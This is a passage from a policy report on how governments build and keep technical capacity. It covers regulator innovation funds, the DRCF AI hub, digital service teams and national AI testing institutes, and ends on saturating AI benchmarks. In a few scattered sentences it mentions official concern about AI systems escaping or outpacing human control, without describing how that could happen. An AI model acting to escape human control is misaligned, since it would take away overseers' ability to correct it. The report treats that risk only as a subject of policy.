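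One claim was that the money lets a regulator try new approaches at little risk. In this account, staff learn by doing the work and teach their colleagues, and the organisation gets better at supporting innovation and helping firms comply. The evaluators rated six such claims for plausibility (whether the explanation makes sense), completeness (whether it leaves out steps or rival causes) and strength of evidence.

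| Claim about the fund | Plausibility | Completeness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It creates a culture of supporting innovation | Very strong | Strong | Strong |
| It makes regulators more capable of supporting innovation | Very strong | Strong | Strong |
| It leads regulators to work together | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| It influences other regulators | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
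| It brings regulators and industry closer | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| It creates better conditions for innovation overall | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

This method is good at exposing a missing step in a causal claim. The evaluators had plenty of evidence that projects publicised their work, and some that regulators abroad had changed their approach, but little on how the publicity led to those changes. Their rating of the claim reflected that gap.

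Contribution analysis is much weaker at showing what would have happened without the money. The evaluators looked for rival causes mainly by asking the people they interviewed, and project leads said the fund was the only reason for their results. But some unsuccessful applicants told the evaluators they planned to continue more slowly as other money became available, so at least part of the funded work might have happened later anyway.

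The ratings may also be generous because the claims changed over time, and a claim reworded to fit the evidence will usually fit it. Kotecha and colleagues explain in their technical report that they rewrote the claims after the short projects ended and again during the long ones, and discussed them in workshops with the fund's staff. The rewriting did usefully separate the well-supported claim about cooperation from the poorly supported one about influence.

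The evaluation drew on 99 interviews and observations, including 70 interviews with people who had led a funded project and 17 with businesses and other beneficiaries. The evaluators did not interview senior managers at the regulators, although the claim about culture depends heavily on what those managers think.

### Change that stayed in the team

The main finding of DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3 final evaluation report* (2026) is that culture change was "typically concentrated within project teams", with limited signs of wider change in their organisations. The most convincing evidence comes from businesses, some of which told the evaluators that they had noticed no real difference when they dealt with other parts of the same regulator, such as the staff who check compliance.

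Project leads gave presentations to colleagues, but the evaluators could rarely tell whether those colleagues used what they heard. NatCen's interim report, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3* (2025), quotes a lead who doubted that the project had had "a massive impact on the culture", because many staff did not know about it. The lead gave more credit to other activities around the project and to the regulator's existing, separate work on culture.

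Kotecha and colleagues treat continued funding as a strong sign of cultural change, because regulators are short of money and would not pay for something they thought useless. Twelve of the 24 projects had found a way to continue. Six regulators or councils said they would fund the work themselves, five had outside money, mostly from government departments, and one planned to charge users. Only the first six are good evidence of what the organisation itself valued, because a grant from a department mainly shows that the department was interested.

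In six projects (25%), the new tool or service was already in full use. US cities kept a similar share of tested messages (27%), but they answered two to six years later, whereas the evaluators interviewed the British project leads at about the time their projects finished. The British figure could rise as other projects mature or fall as budgets tighten.

The evaluators also defined capability as the ability to support innovation and help firms comply. That is only part of oversight capacity, and the evaluation did not test whether staff had become better at finding faults in products.

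### What first-round leads said years later

In June 2023 the evaluators interviewed the leads of five first-round projects, whose funding had ended roughly three to four years earlier. NatCen reports that all five described lasting effects. Innovation had become a priority for the board at one regulator. Another had doubled its innovation team from two people to four, and a third had reorganised a regulatory group of ten into one of nearly 200. One regulator had widened its remit to include renewable energy after its project showed this was feasible.

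Some methods also outlasted the projects. One project had developed a way to trace an innovative product through the rules and find those that block it. The regulator had used the method several times since, and officials in Sweden had adopted it. Another project lead described a quarterly meeting where staff from different parts of government share what they are working on.

These are larger changes than most follow-ups of pilots have found. They should also last, because a strategy, a permanent team or a regular meeting does not depend on one enthusiast. But the fund may not have caused all of them, since a regulator that grows from ten people to 200 has probably also acquired new duties or a bigger budget.

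The choice of interviewees is a bigger problem. Kotecha and colleagues selected earlier projects partly on the government's view of whether their results had lasted, and fewer people took part than they had hoped because staff had left or changed jobs. The project leads they interviewed were therefore more likely than average to have lasting results to report. The share of first-round projects with lasting effects could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other nine had any, to 100%, if they all did as well as these five. The interviews cannot narrow that range, whereas the US city study had an answer about every trial.

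### Staff, contractors, pay and yearly budgets

The projects often had trouble keeping the people they needed. The long projects had up to ten months between winning funding and starting work, and key staff moved to other jobs in that time. On one project, everyone had to work out its purpose again because important contributors to the application had left. Kotecha and colleagues also warn that a regulator may lose the skills needed to keep a new service going when short-term contracts expire.

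Pay made this worse. Some organisations' grading rules capped the salary they could offer, so project leads could not attract skilled staff and sometimes hired contractors instead. This delayed projects and moved some of the practical work, and presumably some of the know-how, outside the regulator.

Contractors brought expertise and industry contacts, and some did excellent work. Others delivered late, did poor work or withdrew. One firm pulled out of running a drone sandbox because it would no longer make a profit. In another project, regulators were studying whether they could share data, and the contractor went beyond its brief to build a trial AI tool for searching the shared data. This was useful, but the contractor gained the experience of building the tool, rather than the regulators.

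The Regulatory Innovation Office's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (RPF3) Evaluation Long-term project case studies* (2025) shows how far a project could depend on outsiders. Argyll and Bute Council wanted to fly delivery drones in airspace shared with ordinary aircraft. A drone company supplied the technical knowledge, and the project lead said the council lacked the expertise even to discuss the matter with the Civil Aviation Authority. The authority was still developing its own drone expertise and could not process the request in time. The trials went ahead in corridors without other aircraft, so they showed that drones could deliver mail and medicines, but not whether they could do so in shared airspace. The council kept good relations with partners such as the Royal Mail, which supported its application to the next round of the fund.

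In this case, a regulator that was not running the project had the scarce skill. That regulator won third-round funding to study hydrogen as an aviation fuel, but this did not give it more people to assess drones.

Yearly budgets also caused difficulties. The fund paid monthly in arrears, and projects had to spend their money in the financial year they had planned it for. The short projects ran from January to August 2023, and leads worried about losing any money they had not spent when the financial year changed in April. The fund's staff usually let them move money between years, but preparing forecasts and chasing signatures took time away from the project. One lead spent a whole day each month on the financial forms.

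A separate grant also protected projects while it lasted. One lead said that outside money meant nobody in the organisation could cut the team to save resources, and other projects survived a restructuring for the same reason. Once the grant ended, the work had to compete with the regulator's ordinary duties. Even with a grant, one council made key staff redundant after its finances collapsed at the start of its project.

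A regulator could avoid this moment by winning another grant. By December 2025 the government was running a fourth round and a separate AI Capability Fund, though it had not yet published the final evaluation of the third. Repeated grants give staff more practice, but a team funded by one competition after another still has no permanent place in the regulator's budget. DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 4* lists the round's aims as keeping the UK at the forefront of regulatory experimentation and creating good conditions for business. Neither aim requires a regulator to show that it kept anything from an earlier grant.

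### Four regulators, one answer

The AI and Digital Hub is the clearest case of a project from the fund leading to something larger. During 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office used its grant to study whether regulators should offer firms joint advice. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) began setting up the Hub that November and launched it in April 2024. The forum's members are the Information Commissioner's Office, the competition authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority.

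DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) describes how the service worked. A firm could ask for free, informal advice if its product was new, used AI or digital technology, offered a public benefit and fell under at least two of the four regulators. Policy and legal specialists from each regulator drafted the answers, with one regulator in the lead. Every regulator involved then had to approve the text. The advice was not binding, and the Hub did not relax any rules.

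The Hub received 30 applications in the year it ran. It gave full answers to nine organisations and partial help to 11, and it published eight anonymous case studies. The remaining ten did not meet the criteria or dropped out. The Hub aimed to answer within eight weeks, but answers took 93 to 169 days. If those are calendar days, that is about 1.7 to 3 times the target.

Some of the delay came from the firms, which often didn't know enough about the rules to ask a precise question. The rest came from the regulators, some of which were still writing their own guidance on the subject. Their approval procedures also differed, and they disagreed on how much risk to accept in informal advice.

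The regulators probably learned most from those disagreements. Staff had to agree on wording that four legal departments could accept, and over the year they became more willing to share early drafts with each other, which revealed disputes sooner. Consultants at the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES), whom DRCF hired to evaluate the pilot, concluded that the regulators had gained significant experience in giving informal advice and more confidence in one another. DRCF acknowledges that fully unified answers remained a goal.

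According to one internal comment, the Hub had helped regulators to see themselves as "enablers" as well as enforcers. The government hoped for this, but it is close to the cognitive capture that Allen warns about in sandboxes. The risk was lower here because the Hub answered questions and did not supervise a product for months. For the same reason, it gave staff little practice in finding out how an AI system behaves.

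The Hub also gives some support to Allen's view that regulators can learn a lot from talking to firms, since its staff learned about new uses of AI in health and finance without any live tests. Nobody has compared this with what they would have learned from running a sandbox for the same money.

### What each answer cost

The Hub cost £1,269,248 in total, including £256,009 to set it up. The total comes to about £63,000 for each of the 20 organisations it helped. This figure measures only cost, so it could make the Hub look like better or worse value for money than it was.

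The figure makes the Hub look worse than it was in some respects. A permanent service would not have to pay the set-up costs again, and without them the cost falls to about £51,000 per organisation. The running costs also include £209,741 for things such as marketing, video, the website and the evaluation. Dividing by 20 leaves out firms that learned from the case studies, and anything the regulators learned. If the experience lets four regulators settle their disagreements faster for years, that could be worth more than the advice.

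In other respects, £63,000 is too low. It counts a partly helped firm the same as one that received a full answer. Dividing the whole cost among the nine full answers gives about £141,000 each. The total also leaves out the Information Commissioner's earlier project and the time firms spent on their applications. The firms told CSES that they had saved time and money, but DRCF does not report how much. One firm decided to concentrate on the British market after getting its answer. That decision might be worth a great deal, but the firm might have made it anyway.

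A marketing campaign produced 3.1 million views on LinkedIn, but the Hub received only 30 applications in the whole year, including those from before the campaign. A more useful measure for the regulators would be how long each answer took, in order of arrival. DRCF says its changes led to quicker handling as the year went on, and it could have confirmed this with little effort by listing 20 dates.

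### After the pilot

CSES recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly and adding other services such as regulatory sprints, which are short bursts of work on a single topic. In October 2025, six months after the pilot ended, DRCF still described this next phase as a plan. It said the Hub's successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, would continue informal advice but focus more on themes, through webinars and sprints.

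The change makes sense for firms, because one event on a common problem can reach far more of them than a letter that takes months to write. The benefit to the regulators' skills is less clear. In the pilot, staff from different organisations repeatedly had to agree on an exact answer to a hard question. In a webinar, each regulator can present its position without anyone having to reconcile them. The new service would preserve more of what staff learned in the pilot if it still produced a few full joint answers each year, even at a high cost per firm.

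So far the regulators seem to have kept mostly working relations and procedures. They were better placed to keep these than in many pilots, because their own specialists wrote the advice and outside firms did the supporting work, such as marketing and early research on what firms needed. But those specialists could still move on, and DRCF's account does not cover how many of them joined the successor.

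### How far to trust the gains

Nearly all the evidence on both schemes comes from people who ran them, and they had reasons to be positive. A project lead might apply to the fund again, and a regulator that had spent over £1 million on a pilot would not want to call it a waste. To limit this bias, the Pioneer Fund's evaluators kept interviews anonymous, avoided leading questions and compared what leads said with monthly progress forms, which fund staff checked against invoices. Such checks are good at catching a project that did not do the work it had charged for, but of little use for finding out whether anyone learned from the work.

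Project leads had no obvious reason to play down their influence on colleagues, so their admission that change had stayed in their own teams is more believable than their claim that the fund was the only cause of it. The businesses' experience also supports that admission. Testimony is more trustworthy when others can check it. For example, records can confirm that a board has adopted a new priority, which makes that claim more reliable than an impression that staff have become "more open-minded".

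By that standard the first-round leads gave better evidence than the later ones, because they mostly described teams, strategies and meetings, whose existence is a matter of fact. But the promise of anonymity that encouraged them to speak freely also makes it hard for outsiders to confirm what they said. The government could solve this by asking every funded regulator to publish a short statement, two and five years later, of what it still uses, who maintains it and which budget pays for it.

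Three bodies that regulate water in England, Ofwat, the Environment Agency and the Drinking Water Inspectorate, used the fund to share data more closely. The government later announced that it would merge the water regulators. The evaluators, Kotecha and colleagues, suggest that the projects may have contributed to this decision but stress that they cannot confirm it. A merger of that size has many causes, and officials could have decided on it without knowing that the projects existed.

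Kotecha and colleagues recommend surveying past recipients every year, which would give a longer record but still rely on self-reports. Following up with the applicants the fund turned down would be more informative. These applicants also had a project they wanted to carry out, so they are a much fairer comparison than regulators that never applied. The evaluators interviewed only a handful of them, once. If the evaluators went back in five years and found that these regulators had set up innovation teams and sandboxes at the same rate as the winners, the fund would only have sped up changes that were going to happen anyway. Project leads guessed that their work would have taken two to ten years longer without the money, and this comparison could test that guess.

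## Expert technical teams inside government, from digital services to AI institutes

A government can employ a standing team of specialists and give it new problems as they arise, instead of funding one project after another. The team keeps practising, so its skills should fade more slowly than those gained in a pilot. But ministers can still close the team, rename it or give it different work. Britain and the United States set up such digital teams in the 2010s, and their histories offer some guide to how long the newer AI institutes may last.

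### The Government Digital Service

GDS, which ran the British Copilot and coding trials, grew out of a prototype. In 2010 Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur who was advising the government, recommended that one central team control its websites. The following year a small group built a prototype of a single site in about three months. The finished site, GOV.UK, opened in October 2012 and gradually replaced hundreds of others.

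GDS recruited many of its first designers and developers from media and internet companies, and its first head, Mike Bracken, came from the Guardian newspaper. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, wanted to cut the cost of government IT and strongly protected GDS. It also had influence over other departments because they needed the Cabinet Office's approval for large IT projects. From 2014, their new online services had to pass an assessment against GDS's standard.

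Maude left the Cabinet Office in 2015, and Bracken and several senior colleagues left GDS within months. GOV.UK Verify, the GDS system for proving identity online, closed in 2023 after attracting far fewer users than planned. In 2021 the government gave digital strategy to a separate office, and in 2025 it merged that office back into GDS.

GDS has nevertheless lasted 15 years under seven prime ministers without a law to protect it, probably in large part because it runs GOV.UK. People use the site every day, so a government that abolished GDS would have to find someone else to run it. GDS also established practices that other departments now follow, including the service standard and a recognised civil service career path for digital specialists with its own pay framework.

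### 18F and the US Digital Service

The Obama administration created two digital teams in 2014, the year after the disastrous launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website. 18F belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal buildings and purchasing, and it charged other agencies for its work. The US Digital Service was part of the White House and sent small teams to agencies in trouble.

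Both hired staff through exceptions to the normal federal hiring process, usually for two years with a possible extension to four. This attracted people who would not have taken a permanent government job. The four-year limit also meant that at least a quarter of these staff had to leave in an average year.

18F's fees were supposed to make it independent of the annual budget, but GSA's inspector general found that it had lost nearly $32 million between its launch and mid-2016. The US Digital Service relied mainly on the president's support. It kept that support when Donald Trump first took office in 2017, and so survived that change of government.

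On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an executive order that turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. The administration dismissed dozens of the original staff in February, and 21 others resigned in protest. GSA closed 18F on 1 March. Congress had not created either team by law, so the administration could change or close them without a vote.

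Others have carried on some of the work of 18F and the US Digital Service. GSA still maintains Login.gov, a shared sign-in system, and the web design standards that the two teams developed. Former 18F employees republished its guides on their own website. The US Digital Service also developed a hiring method in which specialists, rather than personnel staff, judge applicants' technical skills. Congress wrote a similar approach into law in December 2024, a month before the service changed purpose.

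Direct File, a free tool for filing federal tax returns, shows the limits of a successful pilot. Staff from both teams helped the tax authority build it. About 140,000 people used it in a 12-state pilot in 2024, and nearly 300,000 used it the next year, when it covered 25 states. The tax authority had declared the tool permanent but withdrew it before the 2026 filing season, though its code remains public.

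By the end of 2025 the administration was recruiting technologists again, for two-year posts through the US Tech Force, which will have to rebuild some of the experience the government lost when 18F closed. Lewis, who used to run the part of GSA that housed 18F, argued in the Niskanen commentary ten months after the closure that suppliers will define the government's problems for it unless agencies hire, keep and empower civil servants who understand AI.

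### Britain's AI institute

Britain's AI Security Institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that summer, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its founding purpose as building evidence on the risks of advanced AI so that progress would not catch Britain and the world "off guard". The government changed the name again in February 2025, and a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament said the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on.

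The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year and has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In its June 2026 advertisement for a new director, *Director AISI*, the institute reports about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, and calls this the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety. The institute has also awarded more than £27 million to outside research teams.

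The institute tests new models, often before their release, and advises ministers on what it finds. The testing depends on agreements with the companies, because no law lets the institute demand a model or stop a release.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, said that legislation would make AI companies' voluntary commitments binding and give what is now the AI Security Institute more independence. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), replying in *AI Security Institute*, made no commitment and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, repeated this three months later when asked about binding regulatory functions. The legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026*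 (2026).

The government's alternative depends on regulators, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that many of them lack resources, powers and technical AI expertise. Even a well-staffed regulator of medicines or banks would have trouble supervising a model that companies use across industries.

In October 2026 ministers moved a little towards legislation. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI risks, including systems that escape human control. It will also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but the government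 has no general power to block a release.

### Paying and hiring specialists

The AI Security Institute tries to attract specialists mainly by adding a technical allowance to a normal civil service salary. In August 2026, its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advertised the following pay.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
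| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance is about two fifths to half of the total. The post sits outside the pay framework for government digital specialists because, according to the advertisement, it requires deep AI expertise. So the pay rules that helped GDS's generation build careers in government are no longer enough for the people who test frontier models.

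The employer pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary only. At level 7 the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if the whole salary counted. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much as the institute, so people who join it must be giving up money for other benefits, such as public service, access to unreleased models or influence on policy.

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, describes other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Promotion rules are rigid, and security clearance is slow and can exclude experts who have not lived in Britain for long. Standard safeguards such as name-blind applications can make it harder to recognise someone with a rare skill. The institute responded by piloting "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping interviews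 and oversight. Other departments could copy this, but Wallich says spreading such practices will take more effort.

There seems to be no published turnover rate for the institute, so its most important weakness is hard to measure. If technical staff stayed for three years on average, it would have to replace about 33 of every 100 each year to stay the same size, and if they stayed for five, 20. Wallich now works for a US-based non-profit, where he manages a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, so the field still has his know-how although the government has lost it. Before he left, he passed on some of what he knew through a course he developed with a colleague, which reached more than 400 civil servants.

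### New leaders and a new department

The institute has had three directors in under three years. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Oliver Ilott, the first, was promoted within the government, and that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over in late 2025. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) adds that de Zoete helped set up the institute and that its new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, came from DSIT.

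A month later Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, announced that she would leave her full-time roles for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research. She stayed on as its vice-chair and as an adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time position at Stanford.

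The government has lost less know-how through these changes than one might expect from the number of departures. Ilott ran AI policy at DSIT and oversaw the search for the next permanent director, Beaumont is still in the intelligence services, and Leung still advises the institute. Under the June advertisement, the director and the chief research officer are equal co-leaders, so the institute should still have direction if one leaves. Candidates were expected to stay for at least three years, but this was not binding on either side.

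In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department, and moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government fact sheet. GDS is now in the culture department, so the people who build AI tools for government and the people who test frontier models no longer share a parent department. This may make it harder for staff to move between the two jobs.

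Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee that covers science and technology, criticised the break-up of DSIT, saying the departments taking over its work may lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). By early August, ministers had still not confirmed where all its teams would go (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). Civil Service World's commentary *Digital disruption* (2026) called the decision baffling from the viewpoint of digital government.

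The institute came through the reorganisation better than DSIT's other teams might expect to. Its new home, close to the prime minister, was named on the first day. By October it was testing the latest models, so the move did not stop its main work. It had already survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. Nobody has published figures on how much staff time the reorganisation took or how many candidates looked elsewhere because of it.

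### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, the same week as Britain's, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. President Biden's executive order on AI prompted its creation. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the institute's founding director left in February.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rather than abolishing it. The centre kept its role in testing AI for risks to national security, but by March 2026 its stated focus areas also included spreading American AI at home and abroad and following the competition with China, according to a NIST (2026) presentation. MacKenzie was therefore partly right to describe the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and a sign of bipartisan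 support in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for an advocacy group that favours AI regulation.

The name changed again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessing foreign systems. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

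Its leadership has been less stable than the British institute's. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, also took over as the centre's acting head.

The centre's budget is also small. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts it at $11 million, about an eighth of the British institute's, and proposes $28 million for 2027. At the British institute's cost per employee, including computing and grants, $11 million would pay for about 25 people and $28 million for about 65. The real number may be higher because the centre can draw on NIST's other staff, but the 2027 proposal would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%.

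Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would bring its funding to roughly the British level.

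According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance site, the centre has no guaranteed budget, but a draft bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June would authorise three years of funding. An authorisation permits Congress to spend money but does not provide it, so the centre would still depend on each year's budget.

The clearest sign of the centre's weak position came the same month. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd raised with two White House officials reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. Four days later, his office made the request public in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June, so the reported order either did not cover everything or came later. But if the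 reports are true, an instruction was enough to stop other agencies, companies and the public from seeing much of what the centre had learned.

In October Trump also named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority either (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Federal AI policy therefore has another centre of power that a president could create, redirect or dissolve without Congress.

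### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 by an administrative decision, much as Britain and the United States had set up their institutes. Unlike those institutes, the office carries out legal duties, which the EU's AI Act gave the Commission a few months later. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, including testing the models, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from theft.

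The Commission can demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A new Commission president could move or rename the office, but these powers would remain until the European Parliament and the member states changed the law. They postponed several of the Act's deadlines in 2026, but only after months of public negotiation.

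The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy officers as well as technical specialists. Some came from existing Commission units, so the total does not show how quickly the office could recruit. The Commission hires many specialists as contract agents on its normal pay scales, generally for no more than six years. At that limit, about one in six of them must leave in an average year even if nobody leaves early. That is better than one in four at 18F, but a six-year limit is a strange rule for an office that has to supervise the same companies for decades.

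The office has also bought technical help from outside. In 2025 it advertised about €9 million of contracts to evaluate risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. As with the hospitals' scan readers, much of the know-how will probably stay with the suppliers.

### Where each body's capacity sits

The three bodies have different strengths across the five places where capacity can exist.

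| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Probably dozens, judging by its budget | Over 125 in 2025, many of them not technical |
| Routines | Testing before and after release, by agreement | Testing US and foreign models, with publication reportedly restricted in 2026 | Supervision procedures fixed by law |
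| Tools and data | Its own open-source testing software and access to public supercomputers | Published assessments and NIST's measurement expertise | Documents that developers must keep and supply |
| Lasting funding and legal powers | £66 million a year, no statute | $11 million a year, no statute | Commission budget, with power to demand information and impose fines |
| Working relations | Early access to models, close links with ministers and GCHQ | Voluntary agreements with developers | A formal regulator's relationship with developers |

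The British institute seems to have most of the technical skill, while the EU office has the legal powers. British researchers who find a dangerous fault have to persuade the company to fix it, whereas EU officials can order a company to act but may depend on contractors or outside experts to find the fault.

The American centre has little money and few formal powers, but it has an advantage in working with leading developers because most of them are based in the United States. A developer may well cooperate, even though no law requires it to, because it wants the US government as a customer or an ally.

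### Whether a statute would make an institute last

People who want a statute argue that a body without one lasts only as long as ministers want it to. An executive order was enough to give the US Digital Service a new purpose, and an agency's decision closed 18F. CAISI has survived, but it has been renamed twice, lost several leaders and gained a duty to resist foreign regulation. An institute's warnings are also less useful if a minister can stop it from publishing them. Ministers are most likely to want to do this when the warnings concern a company or policy they support.

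In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister Narayan made a related case for expertise by recalling that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. But the example also supports giving experts powers in statute. The act that created the inspectors gave them the right to enter mills and make rules, and their service lasted more than 140 years before it became part of the modern Health and Safety Executive.

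The counterargument is that informality made the British institute possible. The institute describes itself as like "a startup in the government". It had over 100 technical staff within about two years, and used flexible pay and hiring rules that a new public body might not have had. Companies may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to scientists who cannot fine them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, while treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

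The evidence on hiring supports this reply, at least for the first few years. The British government could create the institute within months of deciding to. An act of Parliament would have taken longer and might have fixed the institute's duties too early. The institute's work has since shifted towards security, and the Commission's experience shows how hard it is to change a timetable once it is in law.

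The evidence on trust is much weaker. The British and American bodies have both obtained access by agreement, but there is no similar body that had legal powers from the start to compare them with. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors regularly see confidential information even though they can punish the firms that supply it. The EU's powers to fine developers are only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether companies will share less with the AI Office than with the British body.

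An institute without legal status can still speak out. On 30 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's leaders published an open letter to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The same day, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the institute's view that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a deal on AI in 2027, so the warning suited the government. A warning the government did not want to hear would better test whether the institute can speak out.

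A statute does not guarantee survival. Congress recognised USAID as an independent agency in a 1998 law, but the Trump administration dismantled it anyway. GDS has survived without a statute, and its everyday usefulness seems to have protected it. Everyday usefulness also protected Login.gov after 18F closed. The British and American AI institutes do not yet have this protection, because no routine government decision depends on their test results. If a hospital or a ministry could not buy a model until the institute had tested it, closing the institute would immediately cause problems for other officials.

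The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, because a law can secure a body's existence, budget or freedom to publish without giving it any power over companies. Britain did something like this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research. The 2022 act that created the agency exempted it from normal purchasing and freedom of information rules, and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years. A similar act for the AI Security Institute could protect its technical allowance and its right to publish test results, while leaving access to models voluntary. Parliament could then decide separately whether to give the institute, or another regulator, the power to stop a release.

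## Whether skill in testing AI models stays current

An institute can keep its staff and budget and still fall behind, because the AI models it tests change every few months. A tax reminder letter that worked in 2019 would probably still work today, but a test of what AI can do may be useless after a year. In the depreciation formula, this obsolescence is the part of the loss that continues even if nobody resigns. For each generation of models, a government tester has to check the tasks, the software around the model, the computing budget and the way staff read the results.

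### Tasks that stop measuring

A test can separate stronger AI models from weaker ones only while models solve some of its problems and fail others. In July 2025 the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). Later that month the model solved the one problem that no earlier AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Epoch had revised the problem set between the two scores, so they are not exactly comparable, but the test can no longer rank the best models.

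The same thing happened in hacking, which governments care about more than mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

Replacing a worn-out test takes skilled work. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer benchmark from Epoch, for which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each problem also had to be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Nobody had solved the problems, so no model could have seen the answers in training. A government would need people of similar standing in biology or cybersecurity to write tests for those fields.

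A safety tester also has a harder job than a benchmark designer, because the tester usually wants to know what a model cannot do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Developers have the same trouble. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by the summer, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of that report.

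### Software around the model

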